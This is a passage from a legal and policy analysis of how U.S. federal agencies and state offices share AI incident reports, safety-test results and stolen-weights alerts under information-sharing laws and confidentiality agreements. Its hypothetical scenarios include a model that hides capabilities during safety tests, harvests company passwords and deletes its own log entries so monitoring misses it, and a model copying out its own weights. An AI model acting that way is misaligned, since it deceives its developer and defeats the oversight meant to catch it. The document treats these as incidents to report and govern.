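The submission must also be voluntary, meaning that DHS did not use legal authority to compel it. Because the definition refers only to compulsion by the receiving agency, a developer that had to report an incident to California could still submit the same facts to DHS voluntarily. Finally, the developer must mark the document with a statement that it expects protection under the Act. If it gave the information orally, it must follow up with a written statement within a reasonable time.

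Once these conditions are met, the information stays protected after a state receives it. Section 673 (U.S. Code, 2024) forbids state and local governments from releasing the information under any state public-records law. The state may use it only to protect critical infrastructure and related systems, or to investigate and prosecute crimes. The state needs the submitter's written consent to share the information with anyone else.

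DHS does not need that consent to share the document with a state for the Act's purposes. The Act requires procedures that allow this sharing while protecting the submitter's identity and business information from the public. The sharing should also comply with the Trade Secrets Act, because the federal official can cite a statute that provides for it.

If a company submits information to DHS in good faith, no government or private party may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A state attorney general therefore could not rely on the DHS copy to seek civil penalties for a false safety statement, but could still use an identical copy obtained independently under state law. For example, California could use an incident report it received under its own law even if the developer also sent a copy to DHS.

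Sharing a document under the Act doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, the right to withhold certain documents in court. A federal employee who knowingly discloses protected information without authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison, but the Act's criminal penalty doesn't apply to state employees. The Act also gives companies no right to sue over a breach.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

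The 2015 Act covers more agencies but fewer kinds of information. It applies to information shared with any federal department or component, including CAISI, but protects only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as a security vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm from an incident, including what the attackers took. A defensive measure detects, prevents or mitigates a cyber threat. One example is a software signature used to recognize an intruder's tools.

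The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* permits any "non-Federal entity", which includes a state government, to receive cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from the federal government for a cybersecurity purpose, despite other laws. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 also instructs federal agencies to set up procedures for sharing them. Together, these provisions give a federal official who shares this information with a state good grounds for saying that the law authorizes the disclosure.

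The state must then withhold the information from public-records requesters. For indicators and measures shared with the federal government, the Act goes further and requires officials to withhold them "without discretion". It also preserves trade secret protection and legal privilege.

The developer does not have to approve each transfer to a state, but the state must respect lawful restrictions that the sender places on sharing or use. When CAISI is the sender, it could fail to pass on the developer's restrictions. The developer should therefore designate the information as proprietary and state its restrictions in writing when it first submits the document, and CAISI should repeat them in its message to the state.

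The restriction on use is the part most likely to cause a dispute. A state may use the information against cyber threats, specific threats of death or serious harm, and certain crimes, including espionage and trade secret theft. It may not use the information to regulate a company's "lawful activity", or anything the company does to meet mandatory standards. However, a state with specific authority over cybersecurity may use the information to help develop or carry out rules about information systems.

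A state attorney general might argue that the ban does not protect a company that lied about safety, because lying about safety is not lawful activity. The company could answer that the Act lists the purposes for which a state may use an indicator in law enforcement, and an ordinary civil penalty case is not among them. The company's reading fits the Act better, but the word "lawful" gives the state's argument some support.

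How a developer submits its report also matters. Under the U.S. Code, indicators that companies send by email, web form or automated feed normally go through a DHS system. A company that uses another electronic channel may lose the Act's protection against lawsuits over the sharing. Whether the company also loses the protection against public release is less clear. A developer emailing CAISI about an attack would be wise to send the report through DHS at the same time.

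| | 2002 Act | 2015 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible information | Voluntarily submitted, non-public information about the security of critical infrastructure | Cyber threat indicators and defensive measures |
| Federal recipient | DHS | Any federal agency, normally through DHS for electronic reports |
| Marking by the developer | Essential | Needed to designate information as proprietary |
| State public-records requests | State must refuse | State must refuse |
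| Permitted state uses | Protecting infrastructure; criminal investigations and prosecutions | Cybersecurity; listed threats and crimes; limited use in cybersecurity rules |
| Onward sharing by the state | Only with the submitter's written consent | Subject to the sender's lawful restrictions |
| Expiry | None | 11 December 2026 |

### Whether the 2015 Act is still in force

The Act was in force in early December 2026, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that Congress has extended it only through 11 December. Anyone sharing information after that date needs to check whether Congress has extended it again.

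The original ten-year term of CISA 2015 ended on 30 September 2025. The Act lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, when it lapsed again. President Trump signed the next extension on 3 February. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026), that extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date. The current extension came in September's stopgap funding law.

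Congress could extend the Act again in either of two bills. The House version of the annual defense bill would renew it until 2035 and add a definition of AI. The Senate version contains no renewal. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, objects to any long renewal that doesn't include limits on the government's cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

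A short extension looks more likely. The stopgap law also expires on 11 December, and the White House budget office has asked Congress to prepare for another stopgap that would run to 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Congress has used funding laws to extend the Act before, but a new one would extend it only if it included a specific clause to do so.

Industry groups are pressing to avoid a gap in the Act's protections. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes them saying that Gold Eagle, a Treasury Department clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities with AI, depends on those protections.

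If the Act lapses, information the government has already received should remain protected. Section 111(b) of the Act, as Congress passed it in 2015, keeps the Act's provisions in force for information obtained through authorized sharing before the expiry date. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026) notes that February's extension changed only the date. A federal agency that received a report on 5 December and sent it to a state on 15 December could reasonably argue that the protection continued, but its legal position would be much stronger if it sent the report before the Act expired.

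A report that a developer first submits during a lapse would have no such protection. Congress might cover the gap retroactively, as it did in February, but a state could already have received a public-records request by then.

### A stolen-weights alert

If the FBI learns that intruders have copied a model's weights from a developer's servers and wants to warn California, this transfer is the easiest of the three while the 2015 Act remains in force. The alert can describe how the intruders got in, which vulnerability they used and what they took, because the definition of a cyber threat indicator covers all of these.

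The disclosure can probably also explain what a thief could do with the model, because the definition includes an incident's "actual or potential harm". It should leave out facts that aren't needed to describe the threat, such as the cost of training or the planned release date. The Act wouldn't cover those facts, so the official would need other authority to disclose them. She should also remove any classified assessment of who was responsible unless the recipients have clearances.

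California could first learn of the theft from the warning. The developer has no duty to report it to the state until someone is hurt, and a thief may keep the weights for months before then. California could use the warning to help other organizations defend themselves or to support a criminal investigation, but not to penalize the developer for lawful security practices.

If the 2015 Act has lapsed, the FBI can use a narrower authority in the 2002 Act, which allows the federal government to warn other governments about potential threats to critical infrastructure, provided that it protects proprietary information and the source of any voluntary submission. This authority would cover a short warning that the stolen model could help attackers break into power companies, but probably not a full technical account of the developer's security failure.

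### A biological-risk evaluation

Suppose CAISI tests a model and finds that it gives novices useful help making a pathogen. A state attorney general wants the results because the developer has told the public the risk is low. Neither Act would help the attorney general much.

The 2015 Act concerns threats to information systems, and a model does not threaten one merely by explaining laboratory methods. The prompts that got past its safeguards come closer to being covered, because an indicator can be a method of defeating a security control. But the Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information, and a filter that stops a model from discussing pathogens has a different purpose. If the same prompts also made the model reveal private data, that part of the report might be covered.

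The 2002 Act is also a poor fit, because it protects information that someone submits to DHS, and CAISI produced these results itself. The definition of critical infrastructure includes public health, but a general danger of disease is not the same as a threat to a hospital or a laboratory.

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905) is the main obstacle, and it contains no emergency exception. Classification rules and export controls may also apply, since a detailed record could contain classified information or controlled technology for producing a pathogen. Unless CAISI finds another law that authorizes the disclosure, it should ask the developer to consent to sharing an unclassified summary that gives the risk level and test date but omits the prompts and laboratory steps.

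The developer may refuse, since even a summary could help the state in a case about a misleading safety statement. The attorney general would then have to seek the developer's own copy through an investigation under state law.

### A report of a model deceiving its developer

The 2015 Act may or may not cover a deception report, depending on what the model did. A report that the model altered access logs to hide its entry into a restricted server probably qualifies, because it describes an attack on the integrity of an information system. If the model instead hid some of its capabilities during a safety test, the report describes a serious problem with the model but perhaps not a cyber threat.

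It is also unclear whether an AI model can be the source of a "cybersecurity threat". The statute defines the threat as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorized effort to harm such a system, and it does not require a human attacker. But it excludes actions that the First Amendment protects, which suggests that Congress was thinking of people. A court could still reasonably apply the definition to an AI agent that breaks into a server, because the damage is the same whether a person or an AI causes it.

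The official should go through a mixed report passage by passage. She might send the part about the altered logs as a cyber threat indicator and ask for the developer's consent to share the part about the safety test. Sending the whole report under the 2015 Act would be risky, because a court might find that the safety test part was never eligible. The state could then have to answer a public-records request for that part without federal protection, and the official would have disclosed it without clear authority.

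The federal official may not need to send the report. If the deception counts as a critical safety incident, the developer must already report it to California and, from January, to New York and Illinois as well, so she can first ask the state to check its files. A copy that came directly from the developer is more useful to the state's attorney general, because the federal restrictions on use in civil cases and regulation don't apply to it. If the state receives both versions, it should store them separately and record which one its investigators used.

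## Limits that developers place on onward sharing

In two of those three examples, the federal official had to ask the developer for permission, but the developer may have already answered in an agreement with the agency. A company that voluntarily gives the government a document can first set conditions, which may bar the agency from sharing it even where a statute would allow that. An official who has established her legal authority to share a document therefore still needs to read the agreement that came with it.

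Developers can limit onward sharing only for information they volunteer. A company that must report an incident to California can't withhold the report until the state accepts its terms.

### The main tools

A nondisclosure agreement defines the confidential information, forbids the recipient to reveal it and usually limits its use to a stated purpose, such as testing a model for biological risk. The definition is the most important term for the recipient to check. If it covers everything relating to the model, it probably covers the testers' own findings, and the government may be unable to share the results of its own tests.

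A consent clause requires the recipient to get the developer's permission before passing the information to anyone else. The developer can then check that the new recipient will store the file safely, and can point out the most dangerous passages. But the recipient has to wait for an answer, and the developer may refuse. Asking can also tip off the developer, since a request from CAISI to send a file to a state attorney general reveals that the attorney general is interested.

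Some agreements list the people or offices that may read a document. A short list reduces the chance of a leak and makes the source of one easier to trace, but it goes out of date as staff leave and reporting lines change. According to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), CAISI has no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. A list that names only CAISI wouldn't tell a developer whether that office may read its file. (CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most documents about its work use the old one.)

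A developer can also let officials read a document on its premises or on a locked-down screen without giving them a copy, so the agency can leak only the officials' notes. But the officials can't check details later, and they may struggle to prove what the document said. Software may eventually let officials test an AI system without receiving a copy of it. In March, CAISI began a research project with OpenMined, a non-profit, on evaluating AI systems while the models or data stay confidential (NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026)).

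Redaction removes sensitive passages so that the rest can be shared, but the recipient can't tell how much the missing passages matter. Without the prompts, for example, a state's engineers can't reproduce a test, and without the dates, its lawyers can't show when the company knew the result. A recipient should at least ask for a description of each redaction and the reason for it. SB 53 already requires developers to explain redactions in the documents they publish, as far as the reason for the redaction allows.

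Confidentiality markings warn every later reader and help an agency's records staff recognize when they should notify the developer of a request for the information. They add little work for the recipient unless the developer marks every page, because then readers can't tell which passages need care. A marking supports a claim of confidentiality but doesn't prove it.

Finally, an agreement may require the recipient to return or destroy the document when the work ends. This prevents leaks years later but removes evidence that an investigator might need. An agency can't always agree to this, because federal law lets agencies destroy records only under schedules that the National Archives has approved, and states have their own retention laws. The agency's records officer should approve the clause before anyone signs the agreement.

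### What is public about CAISI's agreements

The texts of CAISI's agreements with developers do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell which of these tools the agreements use or whether they allow CAISI to share anything with a state.

*U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published in August 2024 by NIST, CAISI's parent institute, outlines CAISI's separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memoranda set up a framework for CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, to get access to major new models before and after release.

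CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said those partnerships "reflect updated MOUs". The terms of the 2024 memoranda may therefore no longer apply.

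The May announcement shows that CAISI isn't the only agency involved. Evaluators from across government may take part in tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, regularly gives feedback. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. NIST said that the agreements "support information-sharing", but it didn't say whether a visiting evaluator may take results back to her own agency. The announcement doesn't mention states, so it neither permits nor bans sharing with them.

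At least two developers have accepted the involvement of a second government. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute worked together on security weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems (NIST, 2025). A state could cite this when it asks for similar treatment. But this is limited evidence that developers allow onward sharing, because the British institute may have had its own arrangements with the companies and may not have needed any information from CAISI.

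The public has since learned less about federal testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department took down the part of its website about the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements in May and gave no reason, and that the administration barred CAISI in June from making its assessments of models public.

The terms of the newer federal programmes are also unclear. Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework that June's executive order called for (Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026)). The White House said it had finished the framework but declined to disclose its contents or name the companies taking part. On 7 August the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026),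 which seeks the framework's text, participants and legal basis, and the terms on which companies join the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

A state official who wants a CAISI document needs only four parts of the agreement: the definition of confidential information, the list of permitted recipients, the rule for results that the government produced, and the date when the restrictions end. She should ask CAISI and the developer for the current wording of each. If they refuse, she can ask the developer to consent in writing to the particular transfer.

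### Cooperative research agreements

Limits on sharing also depend on the type of agreement, because federal law sets specific confidentiality rules for a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). In a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner contribute staff, equipment or other resources to a research project. The partner may also contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the partner. The confidentiality rules in 15 U.S.C. § 3710a(c)(7) treat the partner's information differently from the project's results.

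Paragraph (A) bars anyone from disclosing information that the laboratory obtains from the partner if it is a trade secret, or confidential commercial information under FOIA's Exemption 4. It sets no time limit and makes no exception for other governments. A federal official would take a considerable risk by sending a partner's file to a state on the theory that "disclosed" means disclosed to the public. A government lawyer might support that reading by noting that the paragraph borrows its definition from a public-records law, but Congress did not write "to the public".

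Paragraph (B) covers results that the project itself produces. If a result would have counted as confidential had the partner supplied it, the laboratory's director "may provide appropriate protections" against its dissemination, including exemption from FOIA, for up to five years after it is produced. Because the director chooses the protections, the agreement could allow CAISI to show results to a named state office and withhold them from everyone else. The agreement should also record the developer's consent, because the Trade Secrets Act would still apply.

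It is unclear whether CAISI's agreements with developers are CRADAs. NIST called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, and the spokesperson used the same term for the updated versions. NIST did call CAISI's agreement with OpenMined a CRADA, which suggests that the developer agreements are something else. The wording isn't conclusive, because an agreement's legal character depends more on its terms and the authority behind it than on its title, and parties to a memorandum sometimes put the details in a separate contract. An official can find out by asking which statute the agreement cites.

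If the agreements aren't CRADAs, CAISI has to rely on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act, and it can't use the five-year protection for its own results. The developer may also have a weaker remedy. In *Spectrum Sciences v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims found that the Air Force had breached a CRADA by revealing a company's proprietary data to rival bidders. A company with only a memorandum of understanding might first have to prove that the memorandum was a binding contract.

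### What developers accept from one another

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published more about its members' information sharing than CAISI has about its agreements. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the companies in the pilot. The list does not include xAI, which has an agreement with CAISI.

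The information must fall into one of three categories:

- vulnerabilities, such as prompts that defeat a model's safeguards;
- threats of unauthorized access to models or manipulation of them, including who might attack and how;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. A company that learns of a flaw in a rival's model may use this to fix its own safeguards, but not to win the rival's customers.

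These firms will therefore give sensitive information to direct competitors when the subject and permitted uses are narrow enough. That makes it harder for them to argue that no state office could safely receive the same material. Unlike a competitor, however, a state can impose penalties. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties or legal liability, and its agreement does not include enforcement among the permitted uses. The Forum is still exploring how to share with governments, so the agreement doesn't show what members would accept from a regulator.

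The Forum also argues that voluntary sharing should not trigger a legal duty to report, and that voluntary channels suit near misses and early warnings better than mandatory reports do. The point about near misses deserves weight because the state laws require reports of very few of them, so governments would have little to replace this information if companies stopped volunteering it. However, the Forum is an industry group and could be expected to take these positions, and it gives no examples of the concrete safety improvements it claims for the first year.

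### What private terms cannot do

A developer's terms bind the parties that agree to them. They do not change what the law requires of those parties.

Public-records laws can override a government's promise of confidentiality. In *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983), a newspaper asked for financial data that a waste-disposal company had given the city of West Covina to support higher rates. The city had promised to keep the data confidential, but a California appeal court ordered the city to release it and held that the promise could not turn a public record into a private one.

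A confidentiality agreement doesn't defeat a subpoena either, because a contract isn't a legal privilege. It can usually do no more than require the recipient to warn the developer, which can then ask the court to limit who reads the document. As part of a federal agency, CAISI generally doesn't have to obey subpoenas from state courts. A state that wants its records must apply under the agency's rules and, if refused, ask a federal court to review the decision. A state attorney general will often do better to subpoena the developer, which can't refuse merely because it gave CAISI a copy in confidence.

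A nondisclosure agreement also does not excuse a developer from reporting an event that meets California's definition of a critical safety incident, even if the agreement covers the same facts. SB 53 makes an exception only for conflicting federal contracts. CAISI and the developer can avoid such a conflict by including a sentence in their agreement that permits any disclosure the law requires.

SB 53 separately forbids frontier developers from using contracts that stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects. Federal trade secret law also gives any individual immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

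### Privileged documents

A developer that volunteers a document its lawyers wrote can lose attorney-client privilege over it. This privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice out of a lawsuit. Suppose a model deceives its developer's monitoring, and the company's lawyers interview the engineers and write a memo on whether the company broke the law. If the company voluntarily gives the memo to CAISI, it will probably lose the right to withhold it from anyone who later sues.

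The leading case on the West Coast is *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012). A lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators was in a dispute with D.C. Comics when somebody took documents from his firm and sent them to the company. He asked federal prosecutors to investigate the theft. They issued a subpoena for the documents and promised not to give them to non-governmental third parties unless the law or a court order required it. He handed them over, and D.C. Comics demanded everything the prosecutors had received.

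The heirs' side asked the Ninth Circuit to recognize "selective waiver", under which a person could disclose a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. The court refused. It reasoned that the privilege exists to encourage clients and lawyers to speak frankly with each other, whereas selective waiver would encourage frankness with the government. The confidentiality promise did not preserve the privilege. The subpoena didn't preserve it either, because the lawyer had asked for the subpoena and had never asserted the privilege in response.

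Most federal appeals courts that have considered selective waiver agree with the Ninth Circuit, though the Eighth Circuit accepted a version of selective waiver in 1978. California's state courts apply their own privilege law, but in *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004) a state appeal court also found that a company had waived privilege by sharing its lawyers' report with federal investigators, despite a confidentiality agreement.

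Several rules limit how much legal protection a company loses by sharing documents. The separate protection for documents that lawyers prepare for litigation normally survives unless the company reveals them to an opponent or makes it likely that an opponent will get them. It might therefore survive disclosure to CAISI but not to a prosecutor. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, a company that intentionally gives a federal agency one privileged document loses privilege over others on the same subject only if fairness requires a court to consider them together. The rule has no equivalent provision for documents given to a state office outside a court case. Congress has protected privilege for banks that share documents with their supervisors and for submissions under the 2002 and 2015 Acts, but CAISI's testing has no general protection of this kind.

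It is safer for the developer's engineers to write a separate account of what happened, without the legal advice. The government loses little this way, because facts aren't privileged merely because someone told them to a lawyer. An official who receives what looks like a lawyer's memo should stop reading and ask whether the company meant to send it. She shouldn't pass it on until the company answers, even though the first disclosure may already have destroyed the privilege.

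### Who should control onward sharing

The argument for letting developers control onward sharing starts with CAISI's testing being voluntary. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considered what the British and American institutes should share with their counterparts abroad. She warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares it too widely, and that an institute with no legal power to demand information may not know what to ask for. Developers could also withhold information if CAISI shared it with a state against their wishes, even though a state isn't a foreign government.

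Security is the other reason. Each new reader makes a leak more likely, and even a result without further detail can point a rival towards research it would not otherwise have tried. Thurnherr would therefore withhold pre-release results from the wider network until the model is released, then decide case by case whether to share them. She would share evaluation standards by default.

The case against company control is that a developer could use it to keep evidence from the authority that enforces the law. In the earlier example of the biological-risk evaluation, CAISI can't fine the company for telling the public that the risk is low, but New York can if the statement is materially false. An unlimited veto would let the developer cooperate with CAISI while stopping it from sharing the results with New York. New York could still subpoena the company's copy, but only if it had some reason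 to think the test had taken place. It is less likely to have one now that CAISI has stopped publishing assessments.

Developers have a persuasive case for controlling the onward sharing of documents that contain prompts, security details or trade secrets, but a much weaker case for hiding from an enforcer that a test took place and went badly.

### A narrow consent clause

A developer and CAISI could agree on a clause that treats the result of a test differently from the technical record:

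1. CAISI may tell listed state offices which model it tested, when, for which risk, and what level of risk it found. For an unreleased model, it waits until release.
2. CAISI must ask the developer before sharing anything more. If the developer doesn't reply within ten working days, CAISI may treat this as consent.
3. The developer may refuse only to protect security, trade secrets or privileged material, and must then offer a redacted version that describes each cut. The prospect of an investigation or penalty is not a valid reason to refuse.
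4. If someone's life is at imminent risk, CAISI may immediately send what the state needs to respond, even before release, and must tell the developer within a day.
5. A state office may use CAISI's copy to prevent or respond to harm. To seek a civil penalty, it must get its own copy from the developer, which must preserve the document and may not cite its agreement with CAISI as a reason to withhold it.

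By signing, the developer would consent in writing and in advance to the transfers the clause allows. This would reduce the federal official's risk under the Trade Secrets Act, even in an emergency. The clause couldn't authorize the release of classified or export-controlled information, and it wouldn't bind a state that hadn't signed it. Before sending even the short notice, CAISI would need each listed office to accept the restrictions on use and identify the public-records exemption it would rely on.

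In the biological-risk example, New York would learn the result when the company released the model. The state could compare the result with the company's public statement and, if the two conflicted, subpoena the test record. The prompts and laboratory steps would stay with CAISI and the developer unless a court ordered otherwise.

Some developers would object that the notice could start an investigation, and a few might decline testing because of it. No such clause is public, so nobody knows how many would. If CAISI feared losing access, it could limit the notice to results above an agreed level of risk. The state would still learn of the most serious findings, but companies would not have routine ones reported. CAISI and the developer should also apply the clause to any successor body, because CAISI has changed its name twice since 2024.

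## Handling one incident report across two governments

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer in San Francisco concludes that one of its models has deceived it. While writing code for the company's engineers, the model tried to collect passwords for other company systems and deleted entries from its own activity logs, so the monitoring software missed the attempts. This happened outside any test, and the safety team judges that the behavior materially raises catastrophic risk.

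### Which laws apply, and by when

All three states count this kind of deception as a critical safety incident, by the Future of Privacy Forum's account.

The link to catastrophe is the hardest part to judge, although it helps that the listed routes include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York and California define catastrophic risk identically, so a company that reported to only one of them would struggle to explain why.

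New York adds the condition that its act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, according to the New York State Senate's text. A model that ran only in a Californian office might fall outside the act, but in this case engineers in Manhattan also use the model.

| Recipient | When the clock starts | Deadline in this case |
|---|---|---|
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | Thursday 4 March, noon Eastern |
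| Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from learning enough for a reasonable belief | Thursday 4 March, 11:00 Central |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Tuesday 16 March |
| A police force or other suitable authority | 24 hours from discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 Pacific, if the developer sees such a risk at once |
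| Federal agencies | No AI-specific duty as of early December 2026 | None |

The deadlines in the table assume that nobody at the company understood the problem before Monday morning. If an engineer understood what the deleted entries meant at 15:00 on Friday, Illinois's 72 hours would end at 15:00 on Monday, six hours after the company's formal conclusion. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives two starting points, the reasonable belief "or" the determination. A careful developer will count from the earlier one. A company could argue for the later one, but that would let it postpone the deadline by postponing a meeting.

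The 24-hour duty would apply if, for example, the model had used a password to get into a hospital's equipment. The developer would have to tell an authority suited to the incident, which could be the FBI. This is the only part of the state laws that could require a report directly to a federal agency. California and New York make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" the faster duty, so a developer might argue that a report to the police is enough. Filing both reports takes little effort and avoids that dispute.

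A developer that used all the time allowed would tell California 12 days after New York and Illinois. New York could send California its copy of the report in the meantime. Illinois probably couldn't, because its General Assembly limited transfers to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which most likely means Illinois agencies.

### From the filing to the public-records request

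This developer files the same text in all three states on Wednesday 3 March. SB 53 doesn't set a timetable for what California does next, but the one below would be reasonable for an incident that has stopped.

| Date | Step | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 4 March | Triage | Incident lead, California's Office of Emergency Services | Whether the event qualifies, whether it continues, who may read the file |
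| Fri 5 March | Separate a short alert from the technical detail | Incident lead, with an engineer | Both documents, and the reason for each passage held back |
| Mon 8 March | Confidentiality undertaking | The office's lawyer; an authorized Commerce Department official signs | Signed terms, purpose and named readers |
| Tue 9 March | Alert goes to CAISI; notice goes to the developer | The office's director or a delegate | Legal power, reasons on each listed risk, version sent, time of receipt |
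| Fri 12 March | Technical annex goes to two CAISI testers | The same | CAISI's reason for needing it, the developer's comments, copy numbers |
| Tue 16 March | Developer amends its report; California forwards the change | Incident lead | Version 2, and CAISI's confirmation that it replaces version 1 |
| Mon 22 March | The FBI asks CAISI for the annex | California's office | The request, its purpose and the decision |
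| Mon 29 March | A reporter asks both governments for the report | Each agency's records officer | Search results, notices to California and the developer, exemption used |

To triage the report, the official first calls the developer and asks whether the model is still running, whether customers use it, and whether any of the passwords opened a system outside the company. If any answer were yes, she would try to alert CAISI that day. Here the company has switched the model off and found no outside access, so she has time to prepare the file. She restricts it to named staff because the report concerns internal use.

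The alert can be three sentences long:

> On 1 March a frontier developer concluded that a model in internal use had deleted its own log entries to hide attempts to collect passwords. The developer has switched the model off and says the model did not access outside systems. California has a technical account of the incident and will consider requests for it from staff who need it.

The annex names the developer and explains which entries the monitoring software failed to check.

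The confidentiality undertaking contains the terms California needs on readers, purpose and onward sharing. It should also require CAISI to log every copy and to tell California and the developer within a day if it suspects a breach. A large department is unlikely to sign new terms over a weekend, so the two offices should agree on a standard form in advance, with only the readers and purpose left to fill in.

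The official sends the files through an encrypted portal with a separate login for each reader, because email attachments would leave extra copies in both agencies' mailboxes. She also sends each file's hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. CAISI recomputes the code and confirms in writing that it matches, so both governments can later prove which version they held.

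Although she has no duty to, she notifies the developer on 9 March and gives it until Thursday to point out errors or dangerous passages in the annex. If the Attorney General suspected the developer of lying about the incident, she would ask him before notifying it, because the notice could prompt someone to destroy evidence.

In the amended report, the developer explains that the deletions began in January, earlier than it first thought. State law allows amendments but does not require them, so the official should periodically ask whether anything has changed.

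The FBI agent who contacts CAISI on 22 March sits on the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force and wants to check whether the passwords in the annex also appear in an open hacking case. CAISI has promised not to pass the annex on, so it refers her to California. The official agrees to let her and one colleague read it, under a new undertaking that excludes the department's civil litigators. California sends the copy itself, so one log lists every recipient. The state could do little if the Commerce Secretary ordered CAISI to hand over its copy, which is a good reason to keep the annex short.

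The reporter's two requests have different deadlines. California must normally decide within 10 days, by Thursday 8 April, and can rely on the exemption in SB 53. The federal agency has 20 working days, until Monday 26 April, and will probably withhold the annex as confidential commercial information. It has a weaker case for withholding the alert, which California wrote and which contains almost no commercial information. Officials should draft an alert assuming that a newspaper may print it.

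### If someone steals the weights and nobody is hurt

In a variation on this incident, the model behaves as it should, but an intruder copies its weights. The theft causes no known injuries.

California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's office, and Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General would receive no mandatory report, because all three states require one for such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury. No AI-specific federal law would require a report to CAISI, the FBI or DHS either.

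The 24-hour duty applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident, so it doesn't fill the gap. A developer could know that the thief planned to use the model against a hospital the next day and still have no duty under these laws to call the police. Even if the theft later led to an injury, the developer might never learn that the attacker had used its model. If the model had instead copied out its own weights while deceiving the company's monitoring, the deception could be reportable without any injury.

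The developer could volunteer the facts to California, but the state might be unable to keep them confidential under SB 53. In Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the public-records exemption covers a "report of a critical safety incident", and a theft that injures no one doesn't count as such an incident. The developer would be safer sending a cyber threat report through DHS, if Congress has kept the 2015 information-sharing act in force.

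The Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft from earlier in 2026, would probably have reversed both results. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it could have covered the theft. But the definition left out deception, so CAISI might never have received the report in the first case.

### How handling goes wrong

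An investigator can't easily tell from a report whether the company gave notice late, because the states ask on their forms when the incident happened but not when the company first suspected it. The investigator can find out by comparing the filing date with the engineers' tickets and messages. The receiving office can make this easier by asking for the date of first suspicion in its first follow-up question.

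Conflicting versions of a report can arise even when everyone acts in good faith. A developer that files in New York after three days and in California after 15 will have learned a lot in between. If New York sends the early version to the FBI and California sends the later one to CAISI, the two federal agencies could be working from different facts. Comparing the hashes would show within minutes that the versions differ, but someone has to think to ask the other government what it holds.

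Excessive redaction usually shows up in the recipient's questions. If CAISI's first questions all concern facts that California removed, the official removed too much. The developer may also have cut too much before filing, in which case the state can explain that it never received the missing facts. New York lets developers redact the documents they publish, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026) shows that they must keep the unredacted original for five years. The section on incident reports does not give developers permission to redact.

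Copies go unlogged when somebody prints the annex for a meeting or pastes a paragraph into a message. The office can trace a leaked page if each reader's copy has a different number. Both agencies can also periodically search their systems for a distinctive phrase from the annex to find copies that haven't leaked.

A breach at the recipient is the failure the sender can do least to prevent. In January 2024, intruders got into the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a portal that chemical plants used to send security information to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS. Between 23 and 26 January, they installed a web shell, a hidden program for issuing commands, on a remote-access device made by Ivanti. The agency had issued an emergency directive about flaws in that product on 19 January.

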